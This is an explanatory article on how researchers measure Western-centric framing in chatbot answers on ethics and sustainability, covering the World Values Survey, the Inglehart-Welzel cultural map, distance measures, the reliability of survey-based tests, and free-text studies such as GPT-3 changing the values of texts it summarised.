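# Western-centric framing in chatbot answers on ethics and sustainability: how it is measured, what studies find and what changes it

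## What does it mean to call a chatbot's answer Western-centric?

A chatbot's answer is Western-centric when it presents Western values, sources, actors or solutions as normal or universal, usually without saying so. Since about 2022, researchers have tested for this framing in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of them study moral questions, and a smaller group studies questions about the environment. Researchers define "Western-centric" in different ways and compare the answers against different standards.

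A chatbot might be asked how a village in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, should restore its degraded farmland. One answer might blame overgrazing, tree-cutting and population growth, cite the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and a few university soil scientists, and recommend fencing off the land, planting seedlings and finding a foreign donor. Another might start with the droughts of the 1970s and 1980s and colonial-era forest laws that made trees state property, which gave farmers little reason to keep them. It might name Yacouba Sawadogo, a farmer in Burkina Faso who improved the old technique of zaï (manure-filled pits that farmers dig in the dry season to catch the first rain). It might then recommend zaï, lines of stones to slow the runoff, and letting living tree stumps grow back.

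Both answers are accurate, but a villager who reads only the first will conclude that the experts are abroad and local people are to blame. The second answer is not purely local, since an Australian missionary, Tony Rinaudo, did much to spread the practice of regrowing trees from stumps in Niger. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of Western-centric framing. The charge is about a model's default answers, the ones it gives when the prompt names no country, culture or role. It concerns which approach recurs in those answers and whether the text presents it as one among several.

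### Western, Eurocentric, American, WEIRD, Northern

Eurocentrism is the oldest of these labels. Hannah Franzki's 2012 InterAmerican Wiki entry, *Eurocentrism*, defines it as a world-view that takes European history and values as "normal" and superior. Most peoples see the world from their own standpoint, but according to Joshua and Patel in *Eurocentrism*, a teaching module from India, this one is different because it claims to be universal. A Eurocentric writer can describe other cultures with care and still assume that they are all on their way to becoming the modern West. Franzki adds that this depends on treating knowledge as if it came from nowhere in particular, so that ideas with a European history, such as the state or equality, are taken to be valid everywhere. Researchers now look for something very close to this in chatbots, whose answers come without a named author or place of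 origin.

US-centric bias is narrower than Western-centric bias. *Location Not Found* (2026) gives the example of a model that can give Indonesia's legal drinking age but falls back on American norms when someone asks in Indonesian. This default also gives Europeans wrong answers, such as a drinking age of 21 in Berlin, where a sixteen-year-old may buy beer.

WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. The term comes from psychology, where Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, objected that behavioural scientists made broad claims about human beings after testing only people from such societies. Its inventors warned against dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD halves and against treating the word as a scale, but researchers have done both. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, score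 countries on each letter. "Western" is a yes or no based on the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations. The other letters are scored numerically, using average years of schooling, an index of industrial competitiveness, national income per head, and a rating of political rights by the American organisation Freedom House.

"Global North" is shorthand for high-income countries, and "Global South" for the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The closest thing to an official list is *Country classification* by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which divides economies into developed and developing. The developed group is broadly Europe and Northern America, plus Israel, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

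Australia fits all of these labels except "American". Japan is harder to classify. Huntington places it outside the West, while UNCTAD puts it in the developed group. Zhou and colleagues count it as a high-WEIRD country on its total score, even though it doesn't meet the "Western" criterion. Joshua and Patel include Japan in the region people mean by "the West". Argentina meets the WEIRD criteria of Zhou and colleagues without counting as Western, and UNCTAD classes it as a developing economy.

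The distinction between Western, American and Northern bias affects how results are interpreted. If a model's moral answers are closest to those of Australians, that is evidence of a Western bias rather than an American one. If its climate advice relies heavily on Japanese engineering, the bias is Northern and arguably not Western.

### Four things that studies merge

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) defines Western bias as a tendency to default to Western "values, norms, entities, and practices". This is a fair description of how the field uses the term, but it combines several things. Part of the problem is that language-technology researchers rarely define "culture", as *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out, and instead use a region or a language as a proxy for it. An answer can be Western in at least four separate ways.

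An answer can be Western-centric in the values it endorses. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) studies these values on a scale from individualism to collectivism, using attitudes to family duty, authority, divorce, gender roles and religion. For example, a woman in Lagos might ask whether to take a job abroad when her father wants her at home. A model that tells her to put her career first is ranking it above family duty, regardless of how much the model knows about Nigeria.

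Researchers can count the sources and places an answer draws on. In Culture-Gen, a test described in *Mitigating Cultural Bias*, models write about eight topics and researchers record the words and things they mention. When the prompt names no culture, the output matches Western regions best. When the prompt names a culture, models use the word "traditional" far more often for non-Western cultures than for Western ones.

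The term "Western-centric" suggests a standpoint, meaning who is "we" in the text and who is "they". *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) had five models play a reporter and write interviews with local people in ten countries, using 4,000 prompts. Another language model then judged whether each reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. On average, the reporter was an insider in more than 88 percent of the American scripts. For Papua New Guinea, GPT-4o's reporter was an outsider in 73 percent of scripts and Llama 3.1's in 94 percent. The vocabulary also differed, with "inclusion" and "individualism" standing out in the American scripts, "filial", "piety" and "lantern" in the Chinese ones, and "tribes" and "ceremonial" in those for Papua New Guinea. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and all except GPT-4o were small, so the percentages are out of date. The distinction is still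 useful, because a text can be accurate, friendly and full of local detail and still be written from an outsider's point of view.

Finally, the two answers about the Sahel differ most in how they frame causes and solutions. Joshua and Patel, following the Egyptian economist Samir Amin, describe a typical Eurocentric explanation, which attributes a region's poverty to its culture and leaves out its place in the world economy. A chatbot that blames bad soil on herders' customs and never mentions who owned the trees gives the same kind of explanation, without stating any value or getting any fact wrong.

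A single model can show one of these four kinds of bias without the others, so a study that finds one has not shown the other three. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) notes that a model might endorse respect for hierarchy on a questionnaire and still write a blunt, American-sounding email to the boss. It seems just as possible for an answer to cite only African agronomists and still frame the whole problem as a donor would.

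### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers train a language model in two stages, and both can introduce cultural preferences. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. It can then continue any text plausibly, but what counts as plausible depends on who wrote the training text and in which languages. In post-training, developers use example answers and ratings by people or other models to teach the model to answer questions politely and refuse some requests.

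The prompt is the text the model responds to. It includes the user's question and usually instructions from the company that the user doesn't see. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. The choice normally involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers when asked twice.

Small changes in wording shift the probabilities too. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in May 2022 LaMDA, a Google model from before ChatGPT, gave divergent answers to questions about family that differed only in using "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Changing the language can have the same effect, according to earlier work reviewed in *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026). A study of what a model "values" therefore reports an average over a set of prompts, and the result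 depends partly on which prompts the researchers chose.

### Bias or ignorance?

Chatbots often lack relevant knowledge, and a model that has never encountered zaï cannot recommend it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which models ranked American holidays accurately by popularity but did much worse with events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. This ignorance probably shares a cause with the four kinds of bias, namely thin coverage in the training text, but it needs a different remedy. Knowledge is also separate from values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes values as principles for judging and guiding behaviour, and a person can know every fact about a festival without sharing the beliefs behind it.

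Naming the culture in a question and checking whether the answer improves is a fairly good way to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or has a skewed default. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared English questions that stated the cultural context with local-language questions that left it out. The models did better when the context was explicit. Adding one stray local word to the local-language version, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap, which is hard to explain if the models lacked the knowledge. But some of the gap came from refusals to guess where the user lives, which are hardly a Western bias. When no culture was named, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the questions about cities.

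Wan and colleagues gave ChatGPT relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit about each culture before it wrote its interviews. This did not narrow the gap between insider and outsider scripts, but instructions about fair interviewing did. The experiment was preliminary and covered only one model, but it suggests that standpoint, at least, is not caused by missing facts. The cause may not matter much to the person asking. *Location Not Found* argues that a model's knowledge of the local rule is useless if it gives the American one anyway.

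### The World Values Survey and its map

To say that an answer is closer to one society's values than another's, researchers need to know what people in those societies think. Most use the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of national samples on moral, religious, political and social values. It has run since 1981 in over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, surveyed 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which combines that wave with a sister survey in Europe. An eighth wave began in January 2024.

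In a typical World Values Survey (WVS) item, respondents say whether most people can be trusted or whether "you need to be very careful". Regional surveys such as the Afrobarometer cover their regions in more depth, but Zhou and colleagues prefer the WVS because the regional surveys differ in questions, sampling and timing.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised these answers in a chart, the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places each country on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mostly tracks how much religion matters. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual freedom and tolerance. Sweden is far to the right, Russia is far to the left, and East Asian societies are near the top. The United States is low for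 a rich country because Americans are religious and proud of their nation.

Western societies are spread across this map, so a model can be near Sweden and fairly far from Texas. Johnson makes a similar point with WVS data on three Western countries that have broadly similar ideologies but still differ in their values.

A country's or model's position on the two axes is a statistical summary of only ten indicators, out of about 280 questionnaire items by Zhou and colleagues' count. The axes capture over 70 percent of the variation between countries on those ten indicators, but a model and its nearest neighbour might still disagree on much of the questionnaire.

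The map also reflects a particular view of progress. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes societies as moving from the lower left to the upper right as they grow richer and better educated, and calls this an "emancipatory moral progression". This resembles the pattern Franzki describes, in which societies follow a single path and the West is further along it. Researchers can still use the survey answers, which record what people told interviewers, without accepting this account of progress.

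### Biased compared with what?

Bias in an answer can only be measured against a standard. Suppose a chatbot lists ten examples of successful land restoration. If the standard is equal mention of the UN's five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania), a fair list has two examples from each. If the standard is share of world population, a fair list has about six from Asia, two from Africa, one each from the Americas and Europe, and none from Oceania. A list that meets one of these standards is badly skewed by the other, and neither standard accounts for where land restoration has actually worked.

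Expert consensus is the natural standard for factual matters such as soil, but it can reflect where the experts come from. Franzki reports postcolonial scholars' complaint that work from the Global South gains recognition when its authors hold posts at European or American universities. A model that follows the literature will reproduce any such bias in it.

For moral questions, many researchers use the views of the user's own country as the benchmark. The model must then be told the country or infer it. A national survey average also reflects only mainstream views, so a model that matched it would give a secular Egyptian or a devout Swede answers that don't reflect their values. Surveys also can't settle whether a model should match any group's average.

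The choice of measure can even determine whether a remedy counts as a success. Wan and colleagues measure consistency, so they consider a model fair if it writes as an insider, or as an outsider, equally often for every country. On a smaller set of prompts, GPT-4o's reporter was an outsider in none of the American scripts, and the average for the other nine countries was 56 percentage points higher. After the researchers had the model criticise and rewrite its own drafts, that gap fell to 13 points because the reporter became an outsider in 72 percent of the American scripts. In the Chinese scripts, the outsider share rose from 43 to 80 percent.

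## How do researchers measure a model's values with surveys, and how reliable is the result?

In a survey test, researchers ask a model questions that people in many countries have already answered, then work out which country's answers the model's most resemble. The method is inexpensive and produces a single number or a point on a map. It supplied much of the early evidence for a Western bias, and researchers have since applied it to narrower subjects such as opinions on climate change.

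### Collecting the answers

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic assembled 2,556 multiple-choice questions for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Of these, 353 came from the World Values Survey (WVS) and the rest from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. One question is whether men make better business executives than women. Other studies use far fewer questions, and some questions don't suit a machine. For *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) dropped WVS questions about income, health and personal experience and changed "your life" to "human life" in others, leaving 143 questions.

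A country's answer to a survey question is a set of percentages, so researchers need percentages from the model too. The obvious way to get them is to ask the same question many times, with the model's usual randomness on, and count the replies. Libovický found that the average score needs about 100 samples to stabilize and that some other measures need several hundred. Most of the earlier studies that Libovický reviewed used between one and ten.

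Researchers can read a model's answer probabilities directly instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) request the twenty most likely first tokens (pieces of text), keep those that match an answer letter, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100 percent. Needing only one query mattered because they were simulating 2,420 population groups in 59 countries. In their setting, the results agreed closely with written answers. But an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues, which Libovický cites, reported that first-token probabilities in chat-tuned models did not match the answers the models wrote out.

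Both routes can pick up habits unrelated to opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested for this by shuffling the order and letters of the options and collecting 3,000 responses to each question. A model without such habits would pick "A" as often as any other letter, but many models of that time favoured "A". Once the researchers corrected for order and labels, the answers moved towards random choice, according to the review in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). The usual precaution is to show each question with its options in both orders, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does, though many studies skip it.

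### The distance between two sets of answers

Suppose a survey question is whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and the options are "good", "don't mind" and "bad". In an imaginary country, 60 percent of people choose "good", 30 percent "don't mind" and 10 percent "bad". A model gives 95, 5 and 0 percent. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures the gap between these two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

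Call the country's distribution P and the model's Q. The calculation starts from their midpoint M, which is 77.5, 17.5 and 5 percent, and measures how far each of the two is from it:

KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures roughly how much P differs from what M would lead one to expect. It is 0.112 for the country and 0.189 for the model. The average is 0.150, and its square root, about 0.39, is the distance between the country and the model. A second country whose answers split 20/30/50 would be about 0.72 from the same model, so on this item the model's answers are closer to the first country's. Researchers repeat this for every question and average the results for each country.

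Kullback-Leibler divergence alone would be awkward here because, as *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) points out, it has no upper limit and depends on which distribution comes first. The Jensen-Shannon distance has an upper limit and is the same in either order.

In the toy case, the model and the country have the same favourite answer, but they are still 0.39 apart because the model shows almost none of the country's disagreement. A real model showed the same pattern in Durmus and colleagues' study. When it had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. Among Americans, 41.2 percent chose the economy, compared with 48.67 percent of Turks and 83.08 percent of Russians. The model is closest to the Americans of the three but still differs from them by about 40 percentage points,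 so a model can be "most similar to the United States" without closely resembling any country.

The result also depends on how the distance is calculated. Jian and colleagues leave out the square root, so they would report the toy case as 0.15 where Durmus and colleagues would report 0.39. The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "good", a model that always answers "don't mind" and a model that always answers "bad" are both 1 away. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, therefore adds the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the answers would have to move to match. Other studies compare only average scores, so a model that always answers 5 would perfectly match a country split evenly between 1 and 9.

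These measures can rank the same results differently. Libovický compared two of them on four small open models. The two mostly agreed for Mistral 7B, a French model (a correlation of 0.83), but much less for Meta's LLaMA 3 8B (0.28).

### Placing a model on the map

The best-known result is based on the Inglehart-Welzel map rather than a question-by-question distance. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on only the ten items behind the map. Five belong mainly to the horizontal axis: happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, tolerance of homosexuality and a preference for self-expression over security. The other five belong mainly to the vertical axis: the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and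 the qualities people want in children.

To place a model on the map, the researchers convert each answer into the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the human average. If people averaged 4 on the ten-point abortion scale with a standard deviation of 3, a model that answers 10 would score +2. For each of the map's two axes, they then multiply the ten scores by a set of weights and add the results. Tao and colleagues derived the weights from 393,536 survey responses using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers along which people differ most. They then rescale the sums to the units of the published map (1.81 times the first sum plus 0.38, and 1.61 times the second minus 0.01). A model's cultural distance from a country is the straight-line distance between their points on the map.

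The two axes capture 39 percent of the variation between individual respondents, much less than they capture between countries. This is because people in the same country differ from each other more than national averages do.

Each prompt began with a line such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Tao and colleagues tried ten versions of that line and averaged the results, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could test more than one. For the other four models they reported these distances:

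| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country | Average over all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, 0.24 | Jordan, 5.14 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia, 0.86 | Jordan, 4.19 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, 0.21 | Jordan, 4.34 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland, 0.20 | Jordan, 4.10 | 2.42 |

All five models fell near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Their positions were similar on the horizontal axis, where all of them leaned towards self-expression, but varied much more on the vertical axis, where the researchers saw no trend over time.

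The prompt asked the model to answer as an average human being. The rescaling formula puts the average survey respondent at roughly (0.38, −0.01), near the middle of the map, so a model that followed the instruction literally should have landed there. GPT-4o landed next to Finland instead. The test can't show whether its answers reflected its own default values or an estimate of the average human that was skewed toward Nordic values.

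Coordinates from different studies are not always comparable. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for instance, weights every item on an axis equally instead of using weights from principal component analysis, so the same answers would get different coordinates under the two methods.

### How far the position moves

Tao and colleagues varied only the description of the respondent. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test on twelve models and also varied the tone. The twelve include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but most are small open models from 2023 and 2024. Four are Chinese, and one, AceGPT-7B, had extra training on Arabic text.

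Ten of the models gave enough answers for a position. All ten fell in the self-expression half of the map, and their average position was (2.97, 0.59). This is 0.39 map units from (3.35, 0.50), the reference point that Nguyen and Ahmad take from the earlier study. (The match with the 0.39 of the toy case is a coincidence, since map units and Jensen-Shannon distances are different things.)

The average appears to replicate the earlier result well, but individual models vary widely around it. GPT-4o-mini is at (6.05, −1.72), Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39) and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-3B at (1.81, 3.96). Only GPT-4o and another Chinese model, Yi-6B, are within one unit of the group's average, and the typical model is about two units away. On the vertical axis, six models are in the secular half and four are in the traditional half.

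Changing the prompt's tone can also shift a model's answers considerably. Each model answered under a neutral prompt, a friendly one, and a combative one that demanded directness. Mistral-7B moved the most, by up to 2.41 units, which is about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from all the countries in Tao and colleagues' study (2.42). Qwen2.5-3B moved the least, by only 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models further towards self-expression and secular values, so the errors don't simply cancel out.

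Nguyen and Ahmad split the variation in the answers into three parts:

- Sampling noise is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the prompt stays the same and only the random seed changes, over ten runs.
- Prompt noise is the standard deviation over 30 wordings, made up of the three tones and ten descriptions of the respondent.
- The "cultural signal" is the standard deviation between the average answers of the different models.

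The researchers add the variation between runs to the variation between wordings, then divide by the difference between the models' averages. Suppose a model's answers on abortion vary by 0.5 points between runs and 1.5 points between wordings, while the models' averages differ by 1.6. The ratio is 2 divided by 1.6, or 1.25, and any ratio above 1 counts as a failure. Of 117 usable model-question pairs, 49 failed. Answers were least reliable on abortion and most reliable on the qualities people want in children. Newer or larger models were not consistently more stable. For example, GPT-4o failed on six of its ten items, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on two.

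The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, not between countries. A failure means that one run of the survey can't show whether GPT-4o differs from, say, Yi-6B on abortion. The survey might still distinguish a Norwegian answer from a Jordanian one. If every model gave nearly the same Norwegian answer, the signal would shrink towards zero and even slight noise would count as failure. Adding the two kinds of noise also gives an upper limit, and Nguyen and Ahmad note that another standard way of combining them would produce lower ratios. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio, however, is probably too low, because they ran it at settings that left no sampling noise.

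A low ratio doesn't guarantee a meaningful answer either. Qwen2.5-3B passed on all ten items and its answers hardly changed with tone, but those consistent answers match no human population. They place the model so far up the secular axis that it falls outside the chart of the world's countries.

Some models decline to answer certain questions. Meta's Llama3.1-8B declined to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 wordings. The map needs all ten answers, so a model that skips these two has no position on it. Those two questions are also among the ones that separate countries most. If safety training teaches models to avoid contested subjects, refusals will remove the questions that carry the most information. Leaving such models out may also skew the average position of the rest, in an unknown direction.

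If Western training text produces Western answers, AceGPT-7B, which had additional Arabic training, should be closer to Arab countries. But it has no usable position, because it refused the question about national pride under every wording and other questions under some wordings. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the missing pride answer with the middle of the scale. This placed the model at about (0.5, 1.5), near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. They count this as evidence against the idea that training text explains the Western position. That conclusion seems too strong for a position that depends on an answer they supplied, especially since the model took the whole survey in English.

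Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. The researchers first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B refused the survey's original wording, "How important is God", and the reworded item was the noisiest of the ten. When they restored the original wording, the item's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question the method more broadly. They identify three assumptions behind survey tests of models and test each one on five large models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

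One study tested the assumption that a model's cultural alignment is stable, meaning that it belongs to the model and doesn't depend on details of the test. The researchers took 180 of the questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected and changed only the presentation, either by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with a number instead of the text of the option. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

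They also tested the models without mentioning values. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in pairs of contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models then judged 600 of these pairs. Requiring a model to explain its reasoning first greatly changed its apparent preference for long-term over short-term thinking, but barely changed its attitude towards hierarchy.

Libovický found similar effects with ordinary WVS questions. The average squared difference is 0.009 between American and British answers and 0.069 between German and Iranian answers. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering and the researcher sampled many replies, the difference between its answers and the American public's was 0.022. When it reasoned but always chose the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran. Studies that collect one "most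 likely" answer may therefore make models' answers look less like people's than they are in normal use.

Extrapolability is the assumption that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. To test this, Khan and colleagues had models answer Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, on behalf of 65 countries. They grouped the countries using all six dimensions, then compared the result with groupings based on every smaller set of dimensions. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the full version little better than chance, while the match rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, when most of the dimensions were included.

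Real survey data from the same countries behaved in much the same way, so the result is more a warning about short questionnaires in general than a discovery about language models. The warning still applies to a two-axis map. The models Tao and colleagues tested had similar scores on self-expression but different scores on tradition, so a model's position on one axis was little guide to its position on the other.

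Steerability is the assumption that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a given country would. The five models answered the 180 questions as members of 15 nationalities. The average distance between a model and a human population was 6.14 times the average distance between two human populations. The ratio was still 1.94 when software had tuned the prompt on half of the questions. Part of this gap probably arises because a national average tends to sit somewhere in the middle of the scale, while a model picks a single option. How well steering appears to work also depends on the measure. Tao and colleagues measured positions on the map and found that naming the country moved GPT-4o's answers closer to that country's for 71 percent of countries.

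The same paper shows how a test can create a bias. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and got a ranking of countries. When they added a neutral option, the model chose "no preference" in every comparison. Tao and colleagues' prompts also restrict the model's answers, allowing only a score without reasons.

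Research on personality tests offers a partial explanation for this instability. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a questionnaire that includes pairs of opposites such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with one statement tend to disagree with the other, but models that gave one a higher score tended to give the other a higher score too. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models to this kind of response bias, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. The bias was weaker in the most capable models but did not disappear.

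The percentages come from tests of personality and attitudes to risk, so they don't carry over directly to the World Values Survey (WVS). The ten WVS items used for the map also limit the effect of a response habit somewhat, because their scales run in different directions. A model that tends to pick high numbers would rate homosexuality as justifiable, which moves it towards self-expression, but it would also come out as unhappy, distrustful and unwilling to sign petitions, which moves it back. Such a habit could easily blur the differences between models, but it's harder to see how it would move all of them towards self-expression.

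Didenko and colleagues' GYROval test gives somewhat more encouraging results. It replaces survey items with 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and the researchers ran it on twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models made secular or self-expressive choices 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57 percent when acting on a user's behalf. Yet their ranking was more consistent than chance across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, although some models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places.

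No humans took this test, so researchers can use it to compare models with each other but not to determine whether any of them is Western. The test also showed the options in a fixed order. Where the researchers could classify the choices automatically, the secular or self-expressive option came second in more than 90% of cases, so a model that tended to pick the second option would appear to hold secular or self-expressive values.

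### The direction recurs, the coordinates do not

Defenders of the survey results can reply that noise should scatter models across the map, and it doesn't. Durmus and colleagues used different questions and a different measure from Tao and colleagues, and still found their model closest to the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) lists further studies with the same outcome, using the WVS or Hofstede's questionnaire. For a while the evidence came almost entirely from American-made models, an objection raised in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), but the four Chinese models in Nguyen and Ahmad's study were also on the self-expression side.

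The size of the errors also partly supports this reply. The largest shift that Nguyen and Ahmad saw, 2.4 units, is greater than the distance between Finland and the Netherlands, but too small to move GPT-4o from Finland to Jordan, 4.1 units away. The surveys can therefore support the claim that these models' default answers are closer to those of northern Europe and the English-speaking countries than to those of Jordan, Libya or Ghana, but not the claim that GPT-4o has Finnish values. They can't even place it firmly in the West, since Uruguay is only about 1.6 units from its position. For a model near the middle of the map, such as Google's Gemma2-2B at 0.88 on the horizontal axis, even the direction in which it leans is uncertain.

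Agreement between studies is weaker evidence when they share a method. Nguyen and Ahmad reused Tao and colleagues' ten questions, in English, with very similar prompts, so both studies would share any bias in that procedure. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the Western position is at least partly a product of how researchers have given models the survey. Durmus and colleagues' result is stronger corroboration because it doesn't depend on the ten questions or the map.

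Models can lean towards the West overall and still give very un-Western answers in some tests. On Hofstede's questionnaire, GPT-4's answers fitted Chinese values better than American or Arab ones, according to a study cited in *Calibrated to Whom?*. When Johnson tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022, on whether people would object to having homosexuals as neighbours, its answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands.

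Survey researchers also dispute the human side of the comparison. Didenko and colleagues review one such dispute, over Welzel's index of emancipative values, which largely overlaps with self-expression. Sokolov found that the index does not measure the same thing in every part of the world, and that only its questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality compare well across countries. Welzel replies that such tests of equivalence are too strict.

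A model can also match a population's average answers but differ in how answers to different questions are related. In human surveys, some opinions go together loosely. For example, people who want a larger role for religion are more likely to think that mothers of small children should stay at home. Libovický compared these links across all pairs of questions and found them too rigid in every model tested. The models differed from human populations by 1.1 to 2.1 on this measure, while the populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral 7B came closest to the American averages under the same settings that made its answers most rigid.

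Finally, a model's questionnaire answers may not predict its behavior well. Didenko and colleagues cite two studies that tested this. One compared models' stated values with their ratings of matching actions and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, some indistinguishable from zero. The other compared stated values with choices in a donation task and also found correlations below 0.3.

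## How is cultural framing measured in answers written at length?

A chatbot asked about caring for an elderly father gives reasons, sources and examples along with a recommendation. A survey item on whether children owe their parents care would capture only the recommendation. Lee, Yi and colleagues also note in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* that multiple-choice questions test what a model knows about values, which may differ from the values it expresses in its own writing.

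### What changes when models answer freely

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and the 24 in Hofstede's questionnaire, each in four formats. One format used the survey's own options and another reversed their order. In the other two, the model answered in prose and was told either to take a clear stance or to "feel free to express yourself". Every prompt also told the model to answer as a married, well-educated, middle-class man under 50 from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States. The study therefore measures how well models imitate a person from a given country, not how they answer by default.

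GPT-4o matched each prose answer to the nearest survey option. The researchers then compared that option with the country's survey answer, giving partial credit for near misses (an answer one step away on a four-point scale scores two thirds of a point). On the map questions in English, a prose format gave the best match in ten of the 15 pairs of model and country, the reversed options in three and the original options in two. Llama's match with the United States rose from 47 percent with the original options to 78 percent when it had to take a clear stance in prose. DeepSeek's match with Germany fell from 89 to 62 percent.

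Prose formats won 10 of 15 comparisons, but they made up two of the four formats and would win about half the time by chance. When only exact matches count, the original format was the sole winner more often than the two prose formats together. The study is good evidence that the format changes the result, but weak evidence that free-form answers are closer to what people in a country think.

Converting prose answers back into survey options can lose the framing that the prose was supposed to reveal. For Germany and the United States, between 4.75 and 7 percent of the prose answers fitted none of the survey options, mostly on God and abortion, while all the answers for Bangladesh fitted one. In the answers that didn't fit, models wrote that faith is a private matter, or that abortion is a decision for the woman, her doctor and her loved ones. Kabir and colleagues scored these answers as unclassifiable,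 although they suspect that the answers reflect German and American values. The answer on abortion takes the position that it is a matter of individual choice, but that position can't be placed on a ten-point scale.

### GPT-3 and the "American accent"

An early free-text test used summaries because a good summary keeps the position of the original, so any change might show a leaning in the model. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 about a dozen texts with a clear moral or political position and asked for a short summary or an explanation for a second grader. They ran each test three to five times, and in almost every set of runs at least one output changed the text's values, though more often two or three did.

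Australia's firearms law, for example, treats owning a gun as a privilege that depends on public safety, but GPT-3 responded to it with a warning about lost liberties. GPT-3 also turned Angela Merkel's 2015 defence of admitting refugees into a case for limiting immigration. It changed a passage on the sanctity of marriage from the constitution of the Philippines, where divorce is illegal, into a statement that marriage must be heterosexual. It preserved the values in other texts, including a speech by Tarana Burke, the founder of #MeToo, and did best on a UNESCO text about AI and climate change.

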